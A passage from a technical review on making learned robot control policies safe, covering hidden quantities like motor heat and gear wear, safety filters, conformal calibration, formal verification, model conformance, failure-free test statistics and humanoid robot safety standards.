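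Results for touch are similarly mixed. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-based policy to imitate one that also received touch. On four real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and wiping a board, the imitating policy had an average success rate of 72.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for an ordinary camera-based policy and 76.25 per cent for the policy with touch. But in a simulated task of inserting an object into a hole, the policy with touch succeeded 85 per cent of the time, while the imitating policy and the ordinary one both succeeded 25 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues caution that such failures could come from the training method as well as from missing information.

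Imitation can fail when the teacher policy has information that the student lacks. Suppose the teacher receives the true wear of the gears and lands hard on new gears and softly on worn ones. A student without that information sees both kinds of landing in what looks like the same situation. It may learn a medium landing, which is still too hard for the worn gears. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes this as the student averaging out the information that only the teacher had. The problem remains even if the student remembers every observation, because the true state can still be highly uncertain, as *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) points out.

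Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, connect the success of copying a privileged teacher to approximate decodability, a condition in which past observations and actions almost determine the hidden state. They also note a known weakness of this method, that the student does not learn to gather information. A teacher that is given the gear's condition never turns the joint slowly to check its friction, so the student has no such test to imitate.

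A robot does not keep the benefit of a sensor used in training if developers simply unplug the sensor afterwards. When *FELT* (2026) replaced touch readings with zeros, policies trained with touch did worse than policies trained with cameras alone on three of four tasks. In tube insertion, for example, they succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the camera-only policies. Each task had only 20 trials, but the result suggests that a robot trained with a temperature sensor might perform worse after the sensor fails than one trained without it.

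### When past readings can replace a sensor

For some hidden quantities, the robot's history contains enough information. Motor temperature is one, since the Go2 heat model calculates it from past torque, joint speed and the air temperature, given a starting temperature. Even a wrong starting temperature does little harm in the long run. Take two predictions for the same motor with the same inputs but different starting temperatures, and let Δ be the difference between them. Subtracting one heat balance from the other cancels the heat sources and the air temperature:

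C·dΔ/dt = −g·Δ, so Δ(t) = Δ(0)·e^(−g·t/C)

With a time constant C/g of 14 minutes, an initial error of 20 degrees falls to about 7 degrees in 14 minutes and to about 2 in half an hour. An error in the temperature of the robot's body takes longer to shrink. No sensor measures that temperature in the Go2 model, and the values that Ségas and colleagues fitted give the body a time constant of about 48 minutes, ignoring the heat it exchanges with the motors. They assumed that the body started at air temperature, which was reasonable because they let each robot cool down before a recording. The assumption would fail for a robot that restarts right after a battery change.

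An error in the starting estimate of wear does not fade with time. Under Miner's rule, each load adds damage that does not depend on the damage already present. If a used gearbox starts at 0.4 and the software assumes 0, the software's count stays 0.4 too low for the rest of the gearbox's life, even if it measures every load correctly. Measurement errors do not fade either. If the torque estimates are 10 per cent too low and the exponent b in Basquin's law is 5, the software counts only 0.9⁵ = 59 per cent of the real damage.

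Cracks can be worse still, because they may grow faster as they get longer. If cracks double in length every 100 hours, cracks of 0.1 and 0.2 millimetres in two identically loaded gears will differ by 0.8 millimetres after 300 hours.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, make this distinction mathematically. If differences in the hidden quantity shrink over time, a filter can allow for them with a finite safety margin, which gets larger the more slowly they shrink. They also construct a system for which no valid safety guarantee is possible. In this system, the hidden quantity does not affect the filter's inputs, small differences in it grow, and safety can worsen without bound. If there is a limit to how far safety can worsen, a cautious filter may still work by always assuming the worst value. For a gear, however, the worst value is a broken tooth, and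 a filter that assumed one would forbid almost any load.

One of their examples shows that a long history may not help. A motor moves a cart along a track to balance a pole, and the controller receives only the pole's angle and rotation speed. Two simulated runs start with the pole in the same position. In the first, the cart is at rest in the middle of the track, while in the second it is 1.5 metres to one side and already moving. The pole readings and motor commands are identical throughout, but the first cart runs off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second runs off the other end after 1.8 seconds. The model predicts the pole's motion perfectly in both runs, so a monitor like the one in *When World Models Lie*, which becomes more cautious as prediction errors grow, would not react.

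The length of the history also matters. Many policies receive only the last few observations, and in three simulated walking and running tasks, Song and colleagues found persistent errors in predicting the full state, especially early in an episode. A few observations would cover far too little time to show heat building up. A running estimate of temperature or damage, updated at each step, can summarise hours of data in a single number, but someone has to know to track it.

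Robots do not always need to know the hidden quantity precisely. For example, a robot must measure gear wear if it has to jump as high as its gears allow, but not if it always lands softly enough for a worn gear. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, prove an upper limit on the reward that any policy can earn with a given sensor, even if it uses every past reading. The limit depends on how much information the sensor provides and how well the robot could do without the sensor. A designer could use this limit to compare sensors before building the robot, if someone can describe statistically how the hidden quantity varies and how it affects each sensor.

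### Acting cautiously without the information

If neither a sensor nor the robot's history reveals the hidden quantity, designers can still make the filter cautious enough to avoid most failures. Kim and colleagues did this for the rice bottle by using conformal calibration on 50 recorded spills, aiming to miss at most about 12 per cent of them. The camera-only filter then had to block any movement with a predicted failure probability of 0.02 or more, while the filter with touch could use a threshold of 0.24. The team tested each filter in 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

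| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle: filter allowed the pour | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: filter allowed the pour | 18% | 60% |

Both filters missed about as many spills as intended, but the camera-only filter did so by refusing 82 per cent of harmless pours. It allowed nearly the same share of pours from full and empty bottles, as expected of a filter that cannot tell them apart. Calibration changed how often it refused pours but did not help it distinguish the bottles.

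Another approach is to plan for the worst plausible value of whatever the robot cannot observe. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) train a filter against an adversary, a second optimiser that picks the most harmful of the outcomes that are plausible under the world model. On a real Franka arm, this reduced failures from 44 to 13 per cent. In a simulated task, the arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third, without being given the sliding block's mass or friction. Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful recordings under 20 combinations of these properties. The number that avoided failure under all 20 rose from 10 without a filter to 77 with it.

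The filter's usefulness depends heavily on which outcomes count as plausible. When Seo and Bajcsy let the adversary pick outcomes unlike anything in the training data, the filter intervened so much that neither of two learned policies ever completed the simulated task. But if the adversary is restricted to familiar outcomes, the filter may miss the effects of wear. If all the recordings come from robots with new gearboxes, the plausible set may not include the behaviour of an old gearbox, and the filter would not guard against it.

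### Which quantity to label

All these tests and remedies work only if someone has identified the danger. Kim and colleagues installed an infrared camera because they already knew that heat mattered, and they used its images to label the unsafe moments. They needed those labels to calculate the mutual information score that revealed the colour camera's weakness. Calculating the overlap also requires labelling every recorded action as safe or unsafe.

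*Latent Safety Filters* gives a small example of how much this choice matters. The researchers trained 30 pairs of encoders for the cart and pole, this time with the full state as input. In each pair, one encoder was also trained to keep the cart's position recoverable. This reduced the typical error in recovering the position from 14 centimetres to 0.6, though both kinds of encoder imitated the expert controller equally well. The world models' prediction errors did not show which encoders had largely discarded the position, so someone had to know that it was important and include it in the training goal.

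A designer who does not know what causes a failure can still label the failure, for example with a drive's error codes, and test whether the world model predicts it from the robot's usual readings. Poor predictions would suggest that something relevant is missing, and engineers could then try extra sensors on a test robot until the predictions improve. But a gear that is wearing out and has not yet broken on any robot produces no error code, and if nobody suspects the gear, every recording made with it is labelled "safe".

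## Proving that a limit model covers the real machine

Suppose a designer does suspect the gear, writes a limit for it, and builds a model of the damage and a filter that enforces the limit. To show that the robot will keep to this limit, someone has to establish four separate claims. The table illustrates them with motor heat.

| Claim | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The designers stated the right limit | The motor is safe below the chosen temperature, and nothing else fails first | Empirical |
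| The model never understates the danger | The real motor is never hotter than the model's upper estimate | Empirical |
| The policy and its filter respect the model | In the model, no permitted action overheats the motor | Mathematical |
| All of this keeps holding | It is still true of a second robot, after a year of use, and with a retrained policy | Mostly empirical |

Engineers can determine mathematically whether a policy respects a model, because they have both in full as equations and code. The other claims are about the machine, so they need measurements. After retraining, software can repeat the mathematical check on the new policy, but that policy may drive the robot into conditions that nobody has measured.

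Proving one claim does not support the others. For example, a proof that every motor stays below 86 °C does not rule out a blown fuse stopping the robot.

### Checking every input at once

A test shows what a network does for one input, but a proof has to cover every input in a range. Verification software does this by calculating bounds that hold for a whole region. Take a small policy whose input x is a joint angle rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

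torque = 10·max(0, 2x − 1) + 10·max(0, 1 − 2x)

The torque must stay below 12 newton-metres. Over the whole range of x, each of its two terms lies between 0 and 10, so their sum is at most 20. This bound is too loose to prove the limit, because the terms never reach 10 together. If the software splits the range at x = 0.5, one term is zero in each half and the bound falls to 10, which proves the limit for every x. If the limit were 9, a search for counterexamples would find x = 0, where the torque is 10, and the policy would fail the check.

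Learned barrier functions need a more elaborate version of this check. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues verify two conditions on a neural network B in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). B must be negative outside the safe set, and wherever B is zero or positive, the robot must have some permitted command that satisfies dB/dt ≥ −α·B.

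The rate dB/dt depends on the network's slope and on the robot's equations of motion. The software therefore calculates straight-line upper and lower bounds on the network, its slope and the equations. It divides the range of possible states into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and in each one tries to prove that the conditions hold or find a counterexample. If it can do neither, it splits the triangle at its longest edge and tries again.

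### How large a system the software can check

Vertovec and colleagues verified networks for six benchmark problems on a desktop computer with an old graphics card. The fastest case, a network with two layers of 64 units, took 1.7 seconds, while dReal, an established solver that works with the exact formulas, took 635 seconds. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units took 145 seconds, while dReal exceeded its time limit. The slowest problem needed about 3 million regions and 36 minutes, although its network had only two layers of 64 units.

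The number of state variables is a more serious obstacle than the size of the network. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 cells for two variables and 10,000 for four. The 12 joint angles and 12 joint speeds of a four-legged robot give 10²⁴ cells. Splitting only the difficult regions helps, but the amount of computation still grows quickly. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which verifies a related type of function on six simulated systems, acknowledges that this growth can eventually make formal verification intractable.

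Some systems have a structure that avoids the problem. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) study monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. To check a whole cell of states, the software only has to examine its lowest and highest corners. They certified a simulated oscillator network with 13,659 states in about 13 minutes. On a model of interacting populations, the monotone method handled 100 variables in about 10 seconds, while two general methods succeeded with two variables but did not finish within 12 hours with three.

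Heat and wear have this structure. In a heat network like the Go2's, starting a motor hotter under the same load never makes it or its neighbours cooler later. Under Miner's rule, a gear with more damage now will have more damage later if the loads are the same. An engineer can therefore check only the worst starting point and the largest permitted load. For example, in the one-motor model with a conductance of 0.5 watts per degree and air at 30 °C, a motor that starts below 86 °C and never receives more than 28 watts of heat can never pass 86 °C, because 30 + 28/0.5 = 86. With the Go2's heating constant, 28 watts corresponds to a steady torque of about 7.5 newton-metres.

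The robot's movements are not monotone, because pushing harder with one leg can speed up one joint and slow down another. Alavi and colleagues note that a larger monotone system can represent any system, but the resulting bounds are often looser. For a walking robot, it is therefore much easier to prove that 28 watts is safe than that the policy never exceeds it.

### Moving the proof to a monitor and a backup

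Designers can avoid proving anything about the policy by relying on a monitor and a backup controller, as most of the safety filters described earlier do. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement, known as the Simplex design, in the 1990s. The proof depends only on the monitor and the backup, so the policy can be a network of any size, and its developers can retrain it every night.

Mootz and colleagues give a proof of this kind, which resembles the argument for Kiemel and Kröger's braking check but also covers other backups. They call a state recoverable if the backup, starting there, avoids failure for a fixed number of steps and ends in a resting set, which is a set of safe states that the robot never leaves while the backup is in control. The monitor accepts an action only if it leads to a recoverable state, and the backup always leads from one recoverable state to another. A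 robot that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in recoverable states, whatever the policy proposes.

Suppose the backup for an overheating Go2 is to lie down, which takes 3 seconds and requires 20 newton-metres from the hottest motor. According to the heat model, that motor produces 198 watts of heat and warms by 198·3/421 = 1.4 degrees, ignoring cooling. For a limit of 86 °C, the monitor has to intervene before the motor passes 84.6 °C. Once the robot is lying down, its motors exert almost no torque and cool down, so lying down with every motor below 86 °C can serve as the resting set.

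This proof still assumes that 86 °C is the right limit, that the monitor's temperature reading for the motor is accurate, and that the model predicts the backup's path correctly. The backup also relies on the same hardware as the policy. If lying down loads a cracked gear or draws more current than an old battery can supply, the backup can cause a failure that the check did not cover.

### Enlarging a model until it contains the measurements

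An ordinary fitted model predicts a single value, which is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A safety proof needs a model that predicts a range containing every value the real machine can produce. This property is reachset conformance. For every time step k and every test case m, meaning a starting state and a sequence of commands, it requires

Y_real(k, m) ⊆ Y_model(k, m)

where Y is the set of all outputs that can occur. If the model's range contains no unsafe value, the real machine cannot produce one either.

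In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) add error terms with adjustable bounds to an existing model. An optimiser then finds the bounds that give the smallest predicted ranges that still contain every measurement. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) formulates the same problem for physical robots. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) extend the approach to movements that change abruptly on contact and test it on two three-joint robots.

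A motor with a time constant of 14 minutes makes a simple example. Let d be the difference between its real and predicted temperature. About 93 per cent of any difference remains after a minute, and each minute can add a new error w:

d(k+1) = 0.931·d(k) + w(k),  with |w(k)| ≤ α

Suppose the real motor is 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 degrees hotter than predicted after one, two and three minutes. The model allows differences of up to α, 1.93α and 2.80α at those times. The smallest α that covers all three measurements is 0.8/1.93 = 0.41. Over a long walk, the errors can add up to 0.41/(1 − 0.931), or about 6 degrees, so the filter has to keep the predicted temperature below 80 °C to keep the real motor below 86 °C.

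When a limit depends on a part's history, the model must contain the whole history, not just the value at each moment. For example, a model might allow the torque on a gear to have any value between −20 and 20 newton-metres but keep it constant during a run. If the real torque swings back and forth between −20 and 20, every measurement will lie within the model's range, but the model will predict no load cycles and therefore no fatigue.

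Trace conformance is stricter than reachset conformance because it requires the model to be able to reproduce each run as a whole. Lützow and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. Models fitted only for reachset conformance reproduced none of the unseen runs, while those fitted for trace conformance reproduced 98 per cent for the pendulum and 97 per cent for the quadrotor, with predicted ranges of nearly the same size.

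The team also fitted a trace-conformant model to 200 half-second excerpts of recordings from a KUKA industrial arm. The model reproduced about 98 per cent of unseen excerpts, but half a second is much too short to test a model of heat or wear. Longer predictions can be difficult. In one version of the arm's model, the calculated error bounds grew without limit over several steps because friction changes steeply near zero speed. A motor drive that cuts out at a threshold could cause a similar problem.

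### Why measurements can refute containment but not prove it

A single measurement outside the predicted range refutes conformance, but no number of measurements inside the range can prove it. Suppose engineers have recorded 10,000 runs of a joint in which the current never exceeded 30 amperes, and their model contains every run. The joint's drive might work normally up to 50 amperes, or it might cut out at 31. Both drives would have produced the same recordings, so no calculation on those recordings can reveal which one the robot has. A model without a cut-out would be dangerously wrong if the robot has the drive that cuts out.

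Further runs at higher currents would rule out a cut-out at 31 amperes, but not one just above the new maximum, or one that requires a combination of heat, load and low battery that has not yet occurred. Lützow and colleagues state that exact conformance "cannot be certified from finite data". *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) likewise explains that engineers can check conformance only for the samples they have.

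Designers have to fill this gap with assumptions. Some are physical. For example, heat in a winding grows with the square of the current, so engineers can justify predictions beyond the tested range. They could answer the question about the cut-out better with a circuit diagram of the drive than with another 10,000 runs. Other assumptions are statistical, such as that future runs will resemble the recorded ones. If that holds, engineers can calculate a probability of containment, though this is weaker than a proof.

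### An adaptive controller that was stable only in its model

A small gap between model and machine can have large consequences. By the early 1980s, researchers had proved the stability of several adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while they run. Charles Rohrs and colleagues then showed in simulation that these controllers could become unstable if the machine had slight additional dynamics that the proofs left out. In their best-known example, the controller's model of the machine was

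dy/dt = −y + 2u

where u is the command and y is the output. A simplified controller is enough to show the danger. Let it apply u = −k·y, where the gain k sets how strongly it reacts. In the model, the output then follows dy/dt = −(1 + 2k)·y. This is stable for every positive k and settles faster as k rises, so the model gives no reason to limit the gain.

The simulated machine also had a fast extra response, which engineers would write as 229/(s² + 30s + 229), where s is the variable they use to describe behaviour at different frequencies. This response leaves the steady output unchanged and dies away about 15 times as fast as the main one, so a slow test could easily miss it. With the extra response included, the stability of the loop depends on the roots of

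s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

The Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard stability test, requires 31·259 > 229 + 458k, so the loop is stable only if the gain k is below 17.03. A disturbance slowly dies out at a gain of 17, but at 18 it grows until something breaks or saturates.

The adaptive controller could cross this threshold by itself. It kept changing its gains while the output differed from the target, and a small oscillating disturbance kept that difference from disappearing. The gains therefore drifted until the loop became unstable. The stability proof was correct, but only for a machine without the extra response. A policy that keeps learning after deployment could similarly drift past an unmodelled hardware limit.

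Robust control answers this problem by bounding the unmodelled part in advance. As Brunke and colleagues explain, the designer looks for one controller that works for every disturbance within the bounds and then leaves it unchanged. Let w(ω) be the largest relative error of the model at frequency ω, and let T be the response of the modelled loop, here 2k/(s + 1 + 2k). If the unmodelled part is itself stable, the real loop is stable whenever

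|T(jω)|·w(ω) < 1 at every frequency ω

For a gain of 5 and the extra response above, the product never exceeds about 0.65, so the loop would remain stable even if the model's error were 50 per cent larger. But the modelled output settles only about a third as fast as it would at a gain of 17.

Designers can treat constraints the same way. Brunke and colleagues describe tube-based model predictive control, which plans with a simple model but tightens each constraint to allow for the real machine's largest possible deviation from that model. Lowering the motor's limit from 86 to 80 °C in the earlier example follows the same principle.

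Robust control assumes that the model's error is within a stated bound, rather than that the model is right. This weaker assumption is much easier to defend, but the designer still has to supply the bound and can support it only with measurements and knowledge of the hardware.

### Margins for a learned internal state

A filter built on a world model needs extra margins because a proof about the model's latent state does not automatically apply to the robot. Mootz and colleagues describe two such margins.

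One margin allows for errors in predicting the latent state. If the barrier function changes by at most L per unit change in the latent state, and the prediction can be wrong by up to ε, then the barrier's true value can be as much as L·ε lower than predicted. The filter therefore needs a margin of at least L·ε.

The other margin, the fiber defect, allows for the fact that several real states can share one latent state. Let h(x) measure how safe the real state x is, and let x_z be a reference state with latent state z. The defect is

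D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over all reachable states x with latent state z

Suppose h is how many degrees a motor is below its temperature limit. If the reference state is 10 degrees below the limit and the hottest state with the same latent is 4 degrees below it, D is 6. A proof that guarantees a 10-degree margin for the reference state then guarantees only a 4-degree margin for the robot. If the hottest state were 2 degrees above the limit, D would be 12 and the proof would not guarantee that the motor stays below its limit.

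Engineers need the true state to calculate both margins. They can get it from privileged sensors or a simulator, but a defect calculated in simulation does not include the effects of unmodelled gear cracks.

### New software, worn parts and other units

A model that contains all existing measurements can fail to contain new ones after a small change to the system. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test bench for car brakes. The team fitted a model to six braking runs with different temperatures and surface conditions, and it also contained two held-back runs. They then doubled the gain of the controller that regulates brake pressure. In the next run, the pressure built up faster and, between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, left the predicted range. To contain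 that run, the team had to widen the error bound on the pressure response from 1.30 to 1.71 and the one on braking torque from 0.27 to 0.73.

The team had changed only software. Retraining a robot's policy is a comparable change and can alter the robot's movements far more. Lützow and colleagues say that there is no statistical guarantee after such a change until engineers have collected enough new measurements. In the meantime, engineers can use their judgement to widen the bounds and check whether the robot would still be safe.

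When new data arrive, the brake study's update rule requires the new error bounds to contain the old ones scaled by λ. With λ = 1, the model keeps covering everything it covered before, and with λ = 0, the old bounds have no effect. The team chose 0.99 because it had only one run with the new controller. The choice is harder for a robot that is wearing out, because its old recordings come from when its gears were less worn, but discarding them may leave too few data to fit a model. If engineers keep all the old data and only widen the bounds, the filter will block more and more movements as the robot ages.

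The brake study also shows how to handle components whose internal design is secret. The team modelled the brake's hydraulic unit as a black box, using a small neural network with error bounds. A robot manufacturer could similarly supply a model of a motor drive without revealing how its power limiter works. The study proves that conformant models of separate parts combine into a conformant model of the whole system, though usually with wider ranges than a model fitted to the whole. But the statistical guarantee carries over to the whole only if each part is tested in conditions similar to those it meets after assembly. Bench tests of a drive on a laboratory power supply would not meet this requirement.

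All the braking runs used the same disc and pads, so they provide no evidence about differences between units. To cover such differences, the study suggests replacing a fixed hardware value in the model with a range and repeating the safety analysis for the whole range. A robot designer could do this for gearbox friction, with a range that extends from new to badly worn. The proof would then cover every gearbox within the range, but the robot would move more cautiously. Choosing the upper end of the range requires wearing out some gearboxes and measuring their friction.

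## How much testing is needed and what standards ask

Wearing out a few gearboxes shows engineers how far friction can rise, but not how often the finished robot will fail. To find that out, they have to run robots and count failures. The count includes failures from any cause, so the test covers even limits that nobody suspected, but it takes many hours.

Demonstrations provide very little evidence of safety. Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions but nothing about rare situations. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who heads a humanoid developer, similarly distinguishes between being clever on average and being safe in the worst case.

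### Counting hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through n hours without one is then e^(−λn). After n failure-free hours, engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

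e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a test produces no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the hours tested. A hundred flawless one-minute demonstrations total 1.7 hours, so by themselves they can't rule out a rate of 1.8 dangerous failures per hour. To support a claim of at most one dangerous failure per million hours, robots have to run for about three million hours without any. This would take a hundred robots running continuously about 3.4 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

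A robot that fails once per million hours has only a 5 per cent chance of passing this test. One that fails once per ten million hours has a 74 per cent chance. To be likely to pass, a robot must therefore be much safer than the manufacturer is trying to show.

Larger fleets collect hours faster. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) cites an International Federation of Robotics estimate that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025. If these were all the same model and ran nonstop, they would reach three million hours in 18 days. But each robot would have worked for only 429 hours, and a gear that typically breaks after 2,000 hours would probably still be intact on all of them. The rule counts an hour on a new robot the same as an hour on an old one, which is correct only if the failure rate stays constant.

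### What restarts the count

Test hours apply only to the policy and hardware version tested. A new policy may make the robot land harder or hold a crouch for longer, and a revised gearbox may contain a different steel. Strictly, either change resets the count to zero. If a developer sends 100 robots a new policy every week, each version collects 16,800 hours, enough to support a claim of at most one failure per 5,600 hours.

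Counting a policy's test hours conflicts with the popular idea that robots should earn trust by continuing to learn from their failures. Koetsier reports that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit wants companies to show a closed loop in which their robots do this. Such learning may well make the robots safer, but each improvement also replaces the policy whose test hours the engineers were counting.

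Earlier evidence can reduce the testing needed. In a simple Bayesian version of the rule, engineers decide before the test to count what they already know as n₀ failure-free hours, and the bound becomes 3/(n₀ + n). Suppose an earlier policy ran for two million hours without a failure, and they credit half of those hours to its successor. The new policy then needs two million hours of testing instead of three million. The engineers have to justify that credit, for instance by showing that the new policy loads and heats every joint no more than the old one did, although this comparison covers only logged quantities.

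Accelerated tests save more time. If b is 5 in Basquin's law, doubling the load on a gearbox makes fatigue damage build up 32 times as fast, so 94,000 hours of testing are equivalent to three million in service. A hundred gearboxes running at once would reach that total in 39 days. If b is actually 4, however, the factor is 16 and the test has covered only half the intended time. The method also applies only to the failure the engineers chose to accelerate. Doubling the load does not show whether a connector will work loose after two years of vibration, and it may trip the drive before the gear shows any damage.

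### How many recorded failures a filter needs

A safety filter seems to reduce the amount of testing needed. If the policy proposes a dangerous action once per 1,000 hours and the filter misses one dangerous action in 1,000, the robot carries out one per million hours. Conformal calibration can supply the filter's miss rate.

The filter gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses any action that scores at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers take n recorded actions that led to failure and that played no part in training, and they calculate the score of each one. Now a new dangerous action arrives. If it comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. With the threshold at the lowest recorded score, the filter misses the new action only if it ranks lowest of all, which has a probability of 1/(n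 + 1), ignoring ties. To miss at most a share δ of failures, the engineers therefore need

1/(n + 1) ≤ δ, so n ≥ 1/δ − 1

Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most one in ten requires at least 9 recorded failures, one in a hundred requires 99, and one in a thousand requires 999. With too few failures, the only threshold that satisfies the guarantee rejects everything. The 50 spills in the pouring experiment could have supported a guaranteed miss rate of about 2 per cent at best.

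Having more failures than the minimum makes the filter less sensitive to any single one. With 999, one unusual failure with a very low score sets the threshold, and the filter may block nearly every action. With 4,999, the engineers can set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score and keep the same guarantee.

Mootz and colleagues stress that the guarantee is an average over both the random choice of recorded failures and the new failure, so an individual filter may not meet it. If the 999 recorded failures are independent, a given filter has a 37 per cent chance (0.999⁹⁹⁹) of missing more than one in a thousand new failures. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent requires about 2,995 recorded failures, by the same rule of three applied earlier to hours.

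The shortcut also saves less time than it seems to, because at a rate of one dangerous action per 1,000 hours, collecting 999 takes about a million hours. To save substantially more time, engineers have to provoke failures, and these may differ from the failures the robot meets at work.

### How a learning policy breaks the guarantee

The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. According to Mootz and colleagues, this holds if the recorded failures and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution and the engineers fix the scoring method before they look at the recorded failures.

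A policy that keeps learning violates the first condition. Suppose engineers calibrate a filter on 999 hard landings that all score above 0.6, and set the threshold at 0.6. The policy then learns to land softly but hold a deep crouch, which overheats the robot's knees. If the crouches score 0.4, the filter misses all of them instead of one in a thousand. Training with the filter on can have a similar effect. The policy earns reward mainly from actions the filter lets through, so low-scoring actions can become a larger share of the dangerous ones that remain.

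Ageing breaks the assumption more slowly, since recordings from new gearboxes do not represent worn ones. Repeated failures of one robot in one afternoon may share a cause and so provide less evidence than the same number of failures from different robots.

The straightforward remedy is to freeze the policy and the filter before calibrating, then recalibrate with fresh failures after every update. Mootz and colleagues also mention adaptive conformal inference, which bounds the long-run average instead. It adjusts the threshold as outcomes come in, so it needs feedback from failures that the filter has missed. That is tolerable when the failures are drive trips, but a cracked gear is expensive.

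### How ordinary machines reach strict targets

Machine builders routinely meet targets of one dangerous failure per million hours without running a three-million-hour test. ISO 13849-1, last revised in 2023, grades the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions, such as the circuit behind an emergency-stop button. The table lists these grades and the hours of failure-free testing needed to demonstrate each one by the rule of three.

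| Performance level | Average hours per dangerous failure | Failure-free hours needed in a test | Time for 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Over 10,000 | 30,000 | 13 days |
| b | Over 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| c | Over 330,000 | 1 million | 14 months |
| d | Over 1 million | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| e | Over 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |

Builders use calculation to show that a system meets the upper levels. Suppose a switch that cuts the motor power fails dangerously once per 100,000 hours. The builder installs two, either of which can cut the power, and checks both once a day. Both then fail between checks at a rate of about (10⁻⁵)²·24 = 2.4·10⁻⁹ per hour. But heat or a bad production batch can disable both at once. If 2 per cent of failures have such a shared cause, they add 2·10⁻⁷ per hour, which puts the pair at level d.

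This calculation suits a switch, which has a simple task and a failure rate that its manufacturer can measure by testing thousands of copies. A neural network that gets a situation wrong will get it wrong every time, and so will a second copy. Winston Hsu (2026), in *Column*, makes the general point that engineers designed existing safety frameworks for deterministic systems in controlled settings.

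A performance level describes how reliably a function works, not whether its limit is right. A level d cut-out set to 86 °C will almost always act at 86 °C, even if the insulation in that motor fails at 80 °C.

### Robot standards in December 2026

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, gives more explicit requirements for individual safety functions than the previous edition, which set level d as the general requirement. The standard was written for factory robots and does not address the risks of a robot that walks. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a proposal for a new standard, explains that two other standards leave the same gap. The one for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

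The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, a company in the working group, dates the start of the work to July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the standard covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out hazards from severe conditions such as extreme climates, so it won't help manufacturers with motors that overheat in extreme heat. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel European version that began in January 2026.

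The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which covers service robots, is due for replacement. The final draft of the new edition entered the approval phase on 24 July 2025, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed it in that phase in June 2026. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* already refers to a 2026 edition, so manufacturers should check which edition is in force before they design to it. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which is to set out requirements common to industrial and service robots, was only a working draft in June 2026.

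China has started later but plans mandatory standards for humanoid robots. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report for the news agency Xinhua that the industry ministry is inviting comments on the plans from 3 to 9 December 2026. The planned standards include one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety, but the plans contain no limits yet.

None of these documents gives a manufacturer a settled way to rate a neural network as a safety function. The closest guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that sorts AI components by whether existing functional-safety methods can cover them fully, partly with extra measures, or not at all. The report is advisory, and ISO and IEC have been working on a follow-up specification, TS 22440. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also finds that the use of safety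 standards in research lags behind the technology.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

An emergency stop must be either category 0 or category 1. A category 0 stop simply cuts the power, as on a fixed arm with brakes. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power.

The draft for balancing robots defines them as machines that need active control to stay upright and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Brakes that kept a walking humanoid's legs from folding would not solve the problem, because the body would keep moving forward. A simple model treats the robot as a single weight at height l above the ground, moving at speed v. To come to rest over one foot, the robot has to place that foot ahead of its centre of mass by

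d = v·√(l/g)

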